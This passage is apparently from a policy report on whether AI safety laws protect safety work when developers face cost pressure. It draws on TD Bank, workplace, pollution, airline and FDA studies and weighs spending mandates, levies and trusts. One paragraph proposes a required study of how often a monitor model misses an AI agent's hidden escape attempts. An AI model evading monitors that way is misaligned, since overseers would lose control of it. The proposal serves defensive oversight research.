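There is no public evidence that enforcement under the DSA has restored any safety jobs at X or Meta. X's plan covers data and advertisements, and Meta's binding commitments mostly change its forms. X announced in January 2024 that it would hire 100 moderators in Austin, Texas, but this was shortly before its chief executive was due to testify about child safety in the US Senate. X's next EU report still showed fewer moderators than the previous one.

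The Commission could still change this through the case on scam advertisements. But Meta has the right to reply first, and the proposed remedy doesn't specify how many reviewers would be adequate. Meta could respond by training its current reviewers better or by using software that detects more of the scams. If that worked, users would be better protected without any new hires.

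## Legally required safety work under cost pressure: a bank, workplaces and polluters

The cuts at social media companies involved only a few firms, and X's owner disliked some of the legally required work. Banks, factories and airlines have operated under safety laws for decades, so researchers have many more companies to compare. None of these companies develops AI, so the evidence is still indirect.

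The most detailed account of a single budget comes from a bank that had plenty of money.

### TD Bank's flat budget

American banks must watch for money laundering, in which criminals disguise where their money came from. Under the Bank Secrecy Act, every bank needs a program with at least five parts: written policies and controls, a responsible officer, staff training, independent audits and checks on customers. The program has to match the bank's risks, but the Act doesn't specify how much the bank must spend on it. The EU's AI code likewise requires "appropriate" resources without specifying an amount.

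TD Bank, the tenth largest bank in the US, had a qualified officer, written policies and some working controls. In October 2024 it pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money and to run an inadequate anti-money-laundering program. The Department of Justice's *Statement Of Facts*, which the bank accepted as true, says that elements of the program "appeared adequate on paper" and describes how the bank had funded it since 2014.

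Senior executives expected every department to keep its budget the same from year to year, a rule the bank called the "flat cost paradigm". The bank spent less on its American anti-money-laundering program in fiscal 2021 than in fiscal 2018, while its profits rose by about 26%. In 2019 the executive who ran this work across the group mentioned the bank's "historical underspend" on compliance in an email, but the American budget stayed roughly flat. He and the officer responsible for the American program boasted in their self-assessments of keeping to the rule.

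A flat budget is effectively a cut when the work is growing. The bank's software checked payments against rules that the bank called scenarios. One scenario might look for businesses that deposit unusual amounts of cash. Each match produced an alert for an analyst to read, and the bank reported the customer to the Treasury if the activity looked suspicious. A new scenario therefore cost money to build, and more each time someone had to read one of its alerts.

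From at least 2014 until late 2022, the bank added no scenarios and removed at least nine. It also left whole types of payment out of the system, including most checks and all automated transfers to and from other American banks. Between January 2018 and April 2024, it left 92% of its transactions unmonitored. These made up 74% of the total value, or $18.3 trillion, though some carried little risk.

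The bank had switched off its rules for flagging large cash deposits by businesses in 2011, meaning to adjust them, and didn't bring them back until late 2022. In the meantime, a supposed jewelry business deposited more than $122 million in cash in one account. The old rule would have produced about 161 alerts on that account. In all, three criminal networks moved more than $670 million through the bank.

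The bank's treatment of Zelle, a service for sending money by phone, is a good example of compliance-shaped work. In 2020 the bank added Zelle payments to two existing scenarios, which flagged personal accounts with more than $10,000 of deposits or $9,000 of transfers in five days. But the bank capped personal Zelle activity at $10,000 in 30 days, so the scenarios caught almost nothing. In 2021 it told its regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), that it was monitoring Zelle with scenarios. Staff kept asking for a scenario that would work, but late that year managers put the project on hold because it wasn't "an exposed risk or regulatory need".

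An AI developer could do something similar with a biological-risk test so lenient that every model would pass. It could truthfully report that it tests every model for biological risk, and a regulator would have to study the test itself to see the problem.

### A regulator that noticed

The bank's regulators knew about its failures. In 2013 the OCC and the Treasury's financial crimes unit, FinCEN, fined the bank $37.5 million for missing about $900 million of suspicious activity connected with a Ponzi scheme. FinCEN's director criticized the bank's "poorly resourced and trained staff" at the time.

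In 2015 the OCC told the bank to monitor its high-risk customers more closely. Managers suspended work on new monitoring scenarios for these customers in October 2016 for lack of resources, revived it briefly, and suspended it again in 2017, partly because of "cost". At examinations in 2017, 2018 and 2019, the bank told the OCC that the scenarios were in development, but it never introduced them.

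A regulator that spots a problem and accepts a promise to fix it hardly raises p, the added chance of a sanction in the budget inequality. The AI Office could easily do the same if it asked a developer about a shrinking testing team and accepted a hiring plan every year.

Punishing another bank didn't help much either. In February 2018 an American bank settled with the Justice Department, partly because it had stopped testing whether its alert thresholds were too high. TD's executives discussed the case, and one assured a committee that TD ran such tests on every scenario, though it had effectively stopped them by the beginning of that year. From 2018 to 2022 TD properly tested one of its roughly 40 American scenarios.

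TD Bank's criminal penalty came more than ten years after the failures began. The bank was fined $1.43 billion, forfeited $452 million and was placed under an independent monitor for three years, according to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024). ABA Banking Journal's *Anti-money laundering* (2024) puts the total at $3.1 billion, including the amounts owed to other agencies.

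The $3.1 billion penalty averages about $318 million a year from January 2014 to October 2023. Unless the flat budget saved more than that, it was a bad decision even in purely financial terms. The managers who set the budget in 2014 didn't know what the penalty would be. Their best guide was the previous year's $37.5 million fine, about 1/83 of the eventual penalty. The first fines under the AI laws could shape managers' expectations in the same way, and a small one might do lasting damage by leading them to expect small penalties later.

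TD Bank's case shows that a company may underfund legally required work even when it is very profitable, but it can't show what a shortage of money does. It is also a single case, and an extreme one, since banks that fund their programs properly don't have to sign statements of facts. Other banks did better under the same law. In 2019 TD's own managers acknowledged that rivals had introduced safeguards against a scheme involving cash machines in Colombia, and that this was driving the criminals to TD.

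### Injuries when companies are short of cash

*Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) examines how workers' safety changes when their employer has less money to spend. It matches government records of workplace injuries with the accounts of 2,251 American companies from 2002 to 2009. Almost all of these employers had to follow federal or state safety rules.

They first looked at debt, because interest payments use up cash and existing loans make it harder to borrow more. They compared each workplace with itself in other years, allowing for changes that affected its whole industry or state. When a company's debt-to-assets ratio rose by 22 percentage points (one standard deviation), its injury rate the following year was higher by 5.6% of the average rate. The rate of injuries that kept someone off work for at least a day was 6.5% higher. Future debt didn't predict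 injuries, which makes it less likely that accidents caused the debt.

Debt might still be correlated with something else that causes injuries, such as a badly run expansion. Cohn and Wardlaw therefore studied three events that changed some companies' cash for reasons unrelated to safety. They compared the change in injuries at affected workplaces with the change at similar unaffected ones. The table gives their estimates for a one-standard-deviation change in yearly cash flow, equal to 14.6% of a company's assets.

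| Event | Companies affected | Estimated effect on injuries | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax holiday on foreign profits, 2004 | Those with foreign profits gained cash | 8.7% fewer | Assumes companies could spend all of those profits at home |
| Credit crisis, 2007–2008 | Those with large debts due in 2008 lost cash | 11.9% more | The two groups' injury rates were already moving differently |
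| Swings in oil prices, 2002–2009 | Oil producers' other businesses gained cash when prices rose | 8.4% fewer | Only 19 companies were affected |

The credit crisis is the closest of the three to an AI downturn, but it is also the weakest test. Cohn and Wardlaw repeated the test with groups matched on one characteristic at a time, including the earlier trend in injuries. Injuries rose more at the exposed workplaces every time, and the difference was statistically significant in all but one version. The 11.9% is also scaled up from a rise of roughly 3% in the injury rate at companies with debts coming due, whose cash flow fell by about 30% of a standard deviation.

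These companies had good financial reasons to prevent injuries. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate, very roughly, that each injury cost the employer $99,000, partly because workers demand higher pay for dangerous jobs. A company short of cash may still cut safety spending that would pay for itself later. The benefits arrive slowly, and serious accidents are so rare that managers find it hard to prove that the spending prevented any. Both problems are worse for long-horizon alignment research.

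Cohn and Wardlaw also discuss an earlier study by Filer and Golbe, which found that companies with more debt had fewer safety violations. One explanation they offer is that companies short of money cut safety where an inspector wouldn't find a violation. If so, the violation record could improve while more people got hurt. The earlier study is weak evidence, though, because its sample was small and it didn't compare each company with itself over time.

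When a company breaks the terms of a loan, its creditors gain more control over how it operates. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) finds that the resulting push to cut costs makes workplaces more dangerous. An AI developer that needs new money every year might face similar pressure from investors to cut costs, even if it has no bank debt.

But a slump can also make work safer. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) found that injuries and violations at American metal mines rose when metal prices did. Stopping work for a repair costs a mine more when its ore is worth more. But when a mine received extra cash while the value of its ore stayed the same, injuries fell. A recession therefore leaves mines with less money for safety but also less reason to rush.

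The same could happen at an AI developer. With fewer training runs and launches, its researchers would create fewer new dangers and have more time to test each model. But the models it had already released would remain in use, and a desperate company might rush a launch that it hoped would save it.

### Where polluters cut back

Companies don't necessarily cut safety spending evenly. In *Financial Constraints and Corporate Environmental Policies*, Xu and Kim (2022) studied toxic chemicals released by publicly listed American companies from 1990 to 2014, using the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register. They judged how short of money each company was from the language of its disclosures.

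Companies that were short of money released more toxic chemicals. To test whether the shortage was the cause, Xu and Kim used three changes that made money easier to get: the 2004 tax holiday, rises in the value of companies' real estate (which they could borrow against), and flows of money into mutual funds that pushed up share prices. When money became easier to get, toxic releases fell by 8% to 18%, about 14% on average, according to Xu and Kim's own summary. The tax holiday also appears in Cohn and Wardlaw's study, so the two sets of results aren't completely independent.

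*Financial Constraints and Corporate Environmental Responsibility* reaches a similar result by studying a change in American monetary policy that made borrowing easier for some companies than for others. Plants whose owners benefited more from this change released fewer toxic chemicals and were more likely to take steps to reduce pollution.

Xu and Kim's most important finding for AI is that companies short of money shifted spending on pollution control toward areas where the air fails to meet national standards and reduced it elsewhere. American regulators watch plants more closely in those areas and impose heavier penalties. A shortage of money also had a stronger effect when enforcement and outside monitoring weakened.

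Suppose a company spends $5 million a year on pollution control at each of two plants, one in a strictly regulated area and the other in a less strictly regulated area. If it needs to save $2 million, it might raise spending at the first plant to $5.5 million and cut it at the second to $2.5 million. Total spending would fall by 20%, but an inspector who visited only the first plant would see an improvement.

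An AI developer could similarly shift resources from one kind of safety work to another. It might dismiss two alignment researchers to pay for another tester for the evaluations in its Model Report. The polluters' behavior makes it more plausible that required tests would displace research in a downturn.

Both studies measure pollution, not just efforts to control it, so part of the effect could have another cause. For instance, a company with easier access to money might buy new machines to raise output, and those machines might also leak less. Polluters also don't bear most of the harm they cause. Using a government estimate for the Clean Air Act, Xu and Kim estimate that each dollar cut from pollution control costs the public about $60. Nobody has a comparable figure for AI safety work, but a severe accident would probably also hurt many people outside the company.

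### Airline profits and accidents

Airlines operate under some of the strictest safety rules of any industry, but *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) found that they had more accidents after less profitable years. Rose studied 35 American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986 and controlled for factors such as flight length and the harsh conditions in Alaska.

An operating margin is the share of revenue left after operating costs. When an airline's margin was 7.6 percentage points higher, its expected accident rate the next year was 7.4% lower. At the accident rate of the early 1980s, that meant 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. Accidents were so rare that, even with 30 years of data, the main estimate is only borderline significant. The estimate became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline with its own average, so the result isn't simply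 due to some airlines having bad managers who lost money and neglected safety.

The link between profits and accidents was strongest for small airlines, and Rose found no clear effect for the six largest. She suggests that large airlines may have found it easier to raise money, or that the Federal Aviation Administration may have supervised them more tightly. But she couldn't rule out from the accident data that the effect was the same at airlines of every size. Data on lesser incidents from 1981 to 1986 showed a difference by size, but airlines may not all have reported incidents equally well.

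Xu and Kim likewise found that a shortage of money affected small polluters much more than large ones, which regulators watch more closely. This is encouraging for the AI laws, which focus on a handful of very large developers. But TD Bank is a counterexample, because it was large and the OCC examined it every year.

A later study by Madsen, however, found that 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 were safest when their finances were either much better or much worse than in the recent past, according to Brigham Young University. They were least safe when they were close to their financial targets, where a small saving might decide whether managers met them. If AI developers behave similarly, safety work could suffer most in a year that is mildly disappointing but not yet considered a downturn.

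### Random inspections in California

All these studies look at changes in money. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) looks at enforcement instead, using the random selection of some companies for inspection by California's workplace safety agency. Many inspections follow a recent accident or safety complaint, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the inspection from the problems that prompted it. Random selection largely avoids this difficulty.

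The companies studied were small, with an average of about 34 employees, and each operated from a single site in a dangerous industry. The researchers compared 409 inspected companies with 409 that the agency could have chosen but didn't, matching them by industry, region and size. After an inspection, a company had 9.4% fewer injuries a year than it would otherwise have had, and its injury costs were 26% lower. Levine (2012) told Congress there was evidence that the improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period the study covered.

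The researchers found no sign that inspections led to job losses or put companies out of business. The estimated effect on sales was close to zero but less precise. The data were compatible with anything from a fall of 8.4% to a rise of 8.8%, so inspections could have been expensive for some employers.

The Department of Labor reviewed the study and rated its evidence as moderate. The inspecting agency chose companies at random, but the researchers couldn't reconstruct the list it had chosen from, so they selected the comparison group themselves. The two groups had similar injury records before the inspections, which makes a large error less likely. The study also doesn't measure the effect of knowing that an inspector might come, since companies in both groups faced that possibility.

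Together with Cohn and Wardlaw's results, this effect suggests that regular inspections might cancel out much of the rise in injuries from a recession. If a factory has 100 injuries a year and a severe cash shortage raises that by 10% to 110, an inspection that reduces injuries by 9.4% would bring the number to just under 100. This assumes that an inspection works as well at a company with no money to fix what the inspector finds, which neither study tested.

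### No comparison without a mandate

The companies in all these studies already had legal safety duties, so the studies can't measure what the duties achieved. Suppose a cash shortage raises injuries by 10% under the present law. Without the law, the increase might have been 30%, which would mean the law prevents two-thirds of it. But the increase might also have been the same 10%, which would mean the law gives no extra protection in a recession, although it may keep injuries lower all the time.

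The studies come closest to an answer when they compare stronger enforcement with weaker. Xu and Kim compared strict areas with looser ones, and Levine and colleagues compared companies that had an inspection with companies that didn't. In both cases, more enforcement meant better protection, as the budget inequality predicts. But the AI laws of 2025 and 2026 took developers from no specific duties to some, and a study of extra inspections under an old law is weak evidence of the value of introducing duties.

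The amount of harm also doesn't show how much companies cut their safety budgets. Cohn and Wardlaw note that companies generally don't track what they spend on safety, so researchers have to infer the cuts from the injuries. A 10% rise in injuries could follow from a 5% cut in spending or a 50% cut. Only the TD Bank documents show managers deciding what to fund, and they don't come from a recession.

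The studies also measure fairly ordinary harm. Cohn and Wardlaw mention the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people and which federal investigators blamed partly on a decision not to replace a worn valve. Counting sprained backs and cut hands would probably not have revealed the problem with the valve. The severe risks covered by the AI laws are much more like that explosion than like such injuries.

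### Judging AI safety work without injury counts

Some of this evidence should apply to AI developers fairly directly. Their managers also must choose between immediate savings and later benefits, and they know which work a regulator is likely to check. A flat safety budget at a fast-growing AI developer would also be a cut in practice. If 15 people test six models a year and the company starts releasing 12, the same 15 people can give each model only half as much time.

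Other features of the older industries are missing.

| | Older industries | AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that outsiders can count | Injuries, plane crashes, kilograms of chemicals | Few severe accidents, and no agreed count of smaller ones |
| Number of companies to compare | 35 airlines, or thousands of employers | Probably 5 to 15 under the EU's Code |
| What an inspector checks | Often a known hazard, such as an unguarded saw | Whether new methods are good enough for a new risk |
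| Everyday cost of neglecting safety | Higher wages, lost working time, compensation claims | Mostly small until something goes visibly wrong |

The lack of an injury count is the most serious difference. Suppose each of ten AI developers has a 2% chance of a severe accident in any year, and cuts to their safety teams double it to 4%. The chance of a year without any accident falls from 82% to 66%. The chance of five years without one, after the cuts, is 13%. A regulator that waited for accidents could easily conclude that the cuts had done no harm.

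Counting smaller incidents would help, but a company often has to look for those itself. If it halves the team that monitors its AI agents, it may well report fewer incidents while becoming more dangerous. Levine and colleagues faced a similar problem with the injury logs that employers keep for inspectors. An inspection often makes a company record its injuries more thoroughly and so appear less safe. They used compensation claims instead, since inspections don't change the reasons for recording those.

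A shortage of staff can quickly distort such numbers, as it did at TD Bank. Branch employees could report suspicious customers to a central team, which was often understaffed, partly because of the flat budget. In August 2020 a manager approved a procedure that let the team tell branches to stop sending reports about customers they had already reported, unless the activity changed or went on for more than 60 days. These customers included a network that laundered more than $470 million through the bank. Several branch employees took the instruction to mean that the bank was comfortable with what the network was doing.

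## Laws that require research: drug-safety studies and proposals for AI

Most safety laws require companies to test for known hazards and report what they find. Delaney, Guest and Williams doubted that a law could also require foundational alignment research, because the work is so speculative. American drug law does at least allow a regulator to order a company to investigate an unanswered question.

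### How the FDA orders a study

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) usually approves drugs based on small, short trials. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000. A trial with 3,000 patients has a 74% chance of including no cases, but the drug would cause liver failure in about 100 of every million people who take it. Finding such risks takes more research after approval, when the company can already sell the drug and has less reason to pay for that research.

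Before 2007, the FDA could require these studies only in special situations, such as when it had approved a drug early on preliminary evidence or had postponed the trials in children. Otherwise it relied on promises. A law passed that year let it require research into any serious risk of a drug, whether the risk was known, suspected or still unidentified. FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms*, which gives the position in September 2024, describes how the system works:

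- The FDA tells the company in writing which study to do.
- A schedule sets dates for the final study plan, the end of the study and the final report.
- The company reports its progress every year and explains any delay.
- The duty ends when the FDA accepts the final report. The agency can also release the company, for instance because the study has become impossible or the company has withdrawn the drug.

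A company that misses a deadline for one of these safety studies breaks the law unless it shows good cause. The FDA can fine the company, and the law forbids it to keep selling the drug while it is in violation. Companies must also report every year on studies they have only promised to do, but no statute requires them to do those studies.

### How many studies companies finish

*The Fate of FDA Postapproval Studies* (Woloshin, Schwartz and colleagues, 2017) followed 614 studies that the FDA had required in 2009 and 2010. After five to six years, companies had completed 54% of them and hadn't started 20%, according to Drug Topics' *Post-Approval Studies Aren’t Being Conducted*. Another 9% were late, as Emery (2017) reports in *Many Drug Companies Fail to Conduct Timely Safety Checks on Medicines*, and the rest were under way and on schedule. The 54% may be too high, because the researchers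 used the FDA's own status reports, and the agency's older reports counted a study as "completed" if the FDA had released the company from it.

The newest figures look similar. The table shows the status, as of September 2024, of the studies that the FDA required or companies promised in fiscal year 2018.

| Status after six to seven years | Required (316 studies) | Promised (100 studies) |
|---|---|---|
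| FDA accepted the final report | 35% | 69% |
| FDA was reviewing the final report | 6% | 6% |
| FDA released the company | 20% | 13% |
| Late | 24% | 10% |
| Unfinished but on schedule | 15% | 2% |

Companies kept their promises about twice as often as they met their legal duties. The two groups contain different studies, so this doesn't mean the legal duty made things worse. A company can decline to promise a study that looks difficult, and the FDA can then use its legal power to require it. Trials in children also account for much of the poor record of required studies. Of the required studies still open in September 2024, 41% of those in children were behind schedule, compared with 25% of those under the 2007 safety power and 17% of those on drugs that had won early approval. The figure for promised studies was 20%.

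A fairer test of the mandate is what companies study when they have no such duty. RAPS (2019), the news service of a society for regulatory professionals, describes an analysis of 31 new drugs that the FDA had approved without asking for any new clinical study. Their makers ran 600 trials anyway, but only 12% dealt exclusively with the use the FDA had first approved. Most tested new uses or new groups of patients. The FDA's power to require studies changes which questions companies have to study. Without a requirement, these companies still spent plenty on research, but largely on work that could increase sales, much as AI developers favored human feedback and interpretability before any law applied to them.

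### Late studies and weak penalties

Some delays are hard to avoid. Patients who can get a drug from their own doctor have little reason to join a trial of it. In a statement quoted by The Rheumatologist, the FDA also points out that scientific advances and changes in ordinary treatment can make a study impractical or pointless.

Other delays came from the schedule itself. Lincoln Daily News quotes an example from Woloshin and colleagues in which the FDA allowed six years for a one-year study of the drug Welchol in children with diabetes, then added four more. Such a study can count as "on schedule" for most of a decade while doctors keep prescribing the drug without the results.

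The FDA itself sometimes caused delays. After the 2007 law, Congress made it review every study that was still open. The FDA's *The Seventeenth Review of the Backlog of Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments* shows that at the first review, companies had already submitted final reports for 565 of 1,551 drug studies, and the FDA hadn't yet decided whether to accept them. By the end of 2024, it had accepted 1,119 and released companies from 406, leaving 28 studies open. Annual public counts did get the list cleared, though about a quarter of the studies came off it because the FDA released the company.

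Releasing companies from a duty can also make compliance look better than it was. *Approval of Cancer Drugs With Uncertain Therapeutic Value* looked at 17 American approvals of cancer drugs that came with a duty to do further clinical studies. It found a median delay of zero months, but in five cases the FDA had released the company from a duty and counted it as fulfilled on time.

Enforcement has been light. RAPS searched the FDA's warning letters from 2012 to 2017 and found one about a late study, which went to Merck over its diabetes drugs Januvia and Janumet. Woloshin and colleagues wanted shorter deadlines, and penalties for missing them, although they thought the FDA's oversight had improved since 2007.

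The fines are small for this industry. The 2007 law capped them at $10 million per case, before adjustments for inflation, so a company that considered only the fine would skip a $40 million trial even if it was certain to be fined. Losing the right to sell the drug would hurt far more, but companies may doubt that the FDA would take a useful medicine away from patients over a missing study. They probably do many of the required studies because they will need the FDA's approval for their next drug. An AI developer doesn't need a regulator's approval to launch its next model, so it has less reason to stay on good terms with regulators.

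None of these figures separates companies that were short of money from the rest, so they don't show how required research fares in a downturn.

### Which alignment questions could a regulator assign?

The FDA can enforce a research duty because the duty comes with a defined question, a deadline, a named product and a sanction. An official can judge whether the final report answers the question. A company that misses the deadline is in violation, and it has something to lose because the duty is tied to its product. To comply, the company only has to carry out the study properly, whatever it finds.

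Some alignment questions fit this pattern. Suppose a developer sells an AI agent and relies on a second model to monitor it. A regulator could order the developer to measure how many escape attempts the monitor misses when the agent tries to hide them. The developer would submit a plan within two months, run 5,000 trials in four kinds of sandbox and report within nine months. If it missed the deadline, it would have to stop selling the agent to new customers. This would be real research, since someone would have to invent tasks that the agent doesn't recognize as tests. The AI Act doesn't appear to give the AI Office explicit power to order such a study.

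Some AI safety research is about how people can supervise AI systems that are much better than they are at the work being supervised. Those systems don't exist yet, so a regulator has no product to take off the market. No list of experiments is certain to produce an answer, and if a company had none after ten years, the regulator couldn't tell from that whether it had tried. The regulator could assign a piece of the problem, such as an experiment in which a weak model supervises a particular stronger one. But it would have to know which pieces matter, and finding that out is a large part of the research.

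Even the first kind of duty has a weakness in a downturn, because it depends on the product staying on the market. In fiscal year 2024 the FDA released companies from 62 required studies that had become infeasible or whose drugs had left the market. An AI developer could likewise drop an expensive study by retiring the model, which might already be losing money.

### Three ways to protect the money instead

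A law that can't specify the research could still protect its budget. It could require a developer to spend a minimum share of its research budget on safety, pay a levy that funds outside researchers, or set money aside in good years. These rules have different effects when revenue falls. Suppose a developer with $1 billion in revenue and a $300 million research budget loses 40% of its revenue and halves its research budget.

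| Rule | Safety money before the fall | Safety money after the fall |
|---|---|---|
| At least one-third of the research budget | $100 million | $50 million |
| A levy of 1% of revenue | $10 million | $6 million |
| A trust that pays $10 million a year for three years if revenue falls | None from the trust | $10 million a year |

### A minimum share of the research budget

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) made the best-known call for a minimum share in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which *Science* published in 2024. They asked large technology companies and public funders to devote at least one-third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. The research they listed includes interpretability and better oversight of advanced models, which neither the EU's Code nor SB 53 requires anyone to study. It also includes tests for dangerous capabilities, work on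 bias and defenses against misuse. They were appealing to companies and funders, but a legislature could require the same share by law.

If the law requires a minimum share of research spending to go to safety, a company can still shrink its safety budget when it cuts research overall, but its managers can't cut safety first. With a one-third minimum, a company exactly at the minimum has to take at least two-thirds of any cut in research spending from its other research.

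The obvious objection is that companies can relabel existing work as safety research. Suppose the company in the table spends $30 million on long-horizon alignment research. It reaches $100 million by also counting $50 million of existing training on human feedback, which makes its chatbot more helpful, and $20 million of existing work on reliability. In the downturn the minimum falls to $50 million, which the human-feedback work covers, so the company can close the alignment team and still obey the law.

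In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, suggested a way around this in *How to pace the US frontier*. It proposes a minimum share of computing power for safety research, which would start at about 5% and could rise to 25%. A company would have to publish the results and nearly all the code from any work it counted toward the minimum, or else donate the computing power to outside safety groups. Auditors would check that it had published what was required, so they wouldn't need to decide what counts as safety research. If the company counted its human-feedback work, it would be paying for improvements that its rivals could copy the same week.

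If they must publish their code, researchers may avoid experiments on the company's newest systems, because the code would reveal how those systems work. The safety research would then be less relevant. AI Futures Project would allow some redactions and adjust the rules with experience. The rule also can't ensure that the published work is good. The minimum covers computing power but not salaries, so a company in financial trouble could dismiss most of its alignment researchers and use up the quota with automated experiments.

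A second objection is the expense. If at least one-third of research spending must go to safety, a company must spend another $1 on safety for every extra $2 it spends on ordinary research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks who should bear this cost. In Gan's economic model, a developer initially uses 50% of its computing power for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for serving customers. More safety research takes computing power either from customers, who get less service now, or from capability research, which delays better models.

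The better source of computing power for safety research depends on what share of the developer's computing power customers could use once the period of rapid progress ends. If that share is below 63.5%, the developer should take power from capability research as well. Gan also finds that committing to a fixed share for safety research before anyone knows how well it works has little downside, unless it also speeds up capabilities. This gives some support to a fixed-share rule, but the model assumes that computing power keeps growing, so it can't show how the rule would work in a downturn. A company short of cash would presumably prefer to cut research rather than service to paying customers.

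No American bill of 2025 or 2026 appears to set a minimum share for safety research. The closest is the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, and state senator Josh Becker introduced on December 7, 2026. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), the bill would require the leading developers to publish monthly reports on how much computing power they use for safety and how much for advancing capabilities. Independent evaluators would verify the figures. The bill would also cap the share of computing power that companies may use for AI systems that build better AI systems.

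The monthly reports could matter a great deal in a downturn. If a developer cut its safety share from 8% to 3%, the public would know within weeks, whereas SB 53's reports might never reveal it. The cut would still be legal, though. The cap wouldn't direct money to safety either, because a company could use the freed computing power to serve customers. IFP, an American think tank, proposes a similar policy. If automated AI research crossed a danger threshold, the policy would encourage companies to move resources into either wider use of AI or making such research safer. A company under financial pressure would probably choose wider use, because it brings in revenue.

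### Levies that pay for outside research

Under a levy, developers would pay a percentage of their revenue, or a tax on their chips, into a fund that gives grants to universities, nonprofits and government laboratories, so developers would not choose the research themselves. In a 2025 paper that Gan discusses, the economist Charles Jones raised the idea of taxing AI chips to fund safety research.

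A levy could also stop developers from waiting for each other to pay for research. In the earlier example, a $10 million alignment team was worth $4 million a year to each of five developers, so none would fund it alone. A levy of $2 million on each would fund the team and leave every developer $2 million better off.

A levy on revenue raises less money when revenue falls, and a levy on chips could shrink faster because a company can stop buying chips almost at once. To cover the shortfall, the fund could save money in good years. Or the law could set the research budget first and divide it among the developers, as New York does with the cost of its AI office. That would protect research funding when sales fall, but the surviving companies would have to pay more during the downturn.

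Critics might worry that AI developers would capture the fund by seeking seats on its board, and that grant recipients who need access to unreleased models might avoid embarrassing the companies that provide it. The usual answer is to bar the companies that pay into the fund from choosing projects. Italy did this in the mid-2000s, when its medicines agency began to fund independent drug trials from a 5% levy on what companies spent promoting drugs to doctors. Bengio and colleagues suggest adding prizes and advance market commitments (promises to buy something once it exists) to ordinary grants. These suit research that is hard to specify, because the funder only has to recognize a good result, not plan the work. But they pay out only after the work succeeds, so they wouldn't help a team that needs money for salaries this year.

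Governments may also fail to spend the money on its intended purpose. For decades, American nuclear plants paid the federal government a fee for permanent disposal of their waste. The fund grew to more than $40 billion, but the country still has no permanent repository.

In 2026 American politicians proposed several taxes on AI companies, mainly to help workers and the general public. Fortune (2026) lists a plan by Senator Ron Wyden for a new excise tax that would give some of its revenue to displaced workers, and one by Senator Elizabeth Warren to tax AI companies partly on the energy their data centers use. The largest proposal, Senator Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, would impose a one-time 50% tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

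Companies would pay Sanders's tax in stock, according to The Online Citizen's *Sanders introduces bill for 50% tax on largest AI firms* (2026), which would be an unusual advantage in a downturn because they wouldn't have to find the cash. The fund, which Sanders expects to be worth $7 trillion, would pay out 5% of its value a year, or about $350 billion. One percent of that would give safety research $3.5 billion, but the *American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act bill summary* assigns the money to direct payments and to needs such as health care, education and housing. Safety research could still benefit indirectly, since the fund's seven commissioners would include one for AI safety and would vote the public's shares. They could oppose the closure of an alignment team if they knew about it.

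Congress could also pay for research out of general taxes. Rep. Obernolte's *The Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft that would override state laws on AI development, has sections on federal "grand challenges" and a national AI research resource. Research funded this way wouldn't depend directly on AI companies' revenue, but it would have to compete with other federal spending.

### Money set aside before the downturn

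Decades before an American nuclear plant is taken apart, its owner has to show that it can pay for the work. Many owners do this by paying into a trust outside their control. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets a minimum amount by formula and checks the balance at least every two years. An owner in financial trouble can't spend the trust's money on salaries or debts.

A similar trust could protect an alignment team. Suppose the hypothetical company, whose team costs $10 million a year and has a commercial value of $4 million, has to deposit $30 million in a trust during a boom. If its revenue later falls by more than 20%, the trust pays for three years of alignment research and nothing else. The team's cost to the company in the budget inequality is then close to zero, because closing the team would free no money for other uses. Managers would keep the team for its $4 million of value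 even if p, the chance that a regulator catches and punishes a cut, were zero. The trust also has its money before the downturn starts, while a spending share or a levy needs someone to check or collect the money during the downturn.

Market losses can shrink the trust just when the company needs it. After share prices fell in 2008, the Commission asked the owners of several nuclear plants how they would make up apparent shortfalls. A reactor owner usually has years to recover the losses, but an alignment team would need the money immediately, so its trust would have to hold cash or short-term government bonds.

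Companies would object that the deposit ties up capital while they are trying to grow quickly. This objection isn't very persuasive for the largest developers, since OpenAI expected to burn $30 million about every six hours in 2026. The deposit would be a heavier burden for a young company with little revenue. A law could exempt such companies or let them pay in gradually.

The size of the deposit is harder to decide. Engineers can estimate the cost of dismantling a reactor because they know what the finished job looks like, but nobody can estimate the cost of solving alignment. The law could instead require three years of the team's current budget, but that would reward companies for keeping their teams small, much as SB 53 rewards them for promising little. Tying the deposit to spending on training would avoid this, since a company would owe more as it built larger models, whatever it spent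 on safety.

Relabelling would again be a problem when the company asked for the money, because it could bill the trust for its product engineers. An independent trustee could agree to pay only for published research, but that would bring back the problem of experiments on secret systems.

A trust also can't make researchers stay at a company they no longer believe in, but it could let their work move elsewhere. If the developer closed its team or went bankrupt, the trustee could offer the remaining money to a university or nonprofit that hired the researchers. The researchers would lose access to the company's models unless the law required the company to keep providing access. No bill introduced in 2025 or 2026 appears to propose such a trust for AI safety research.
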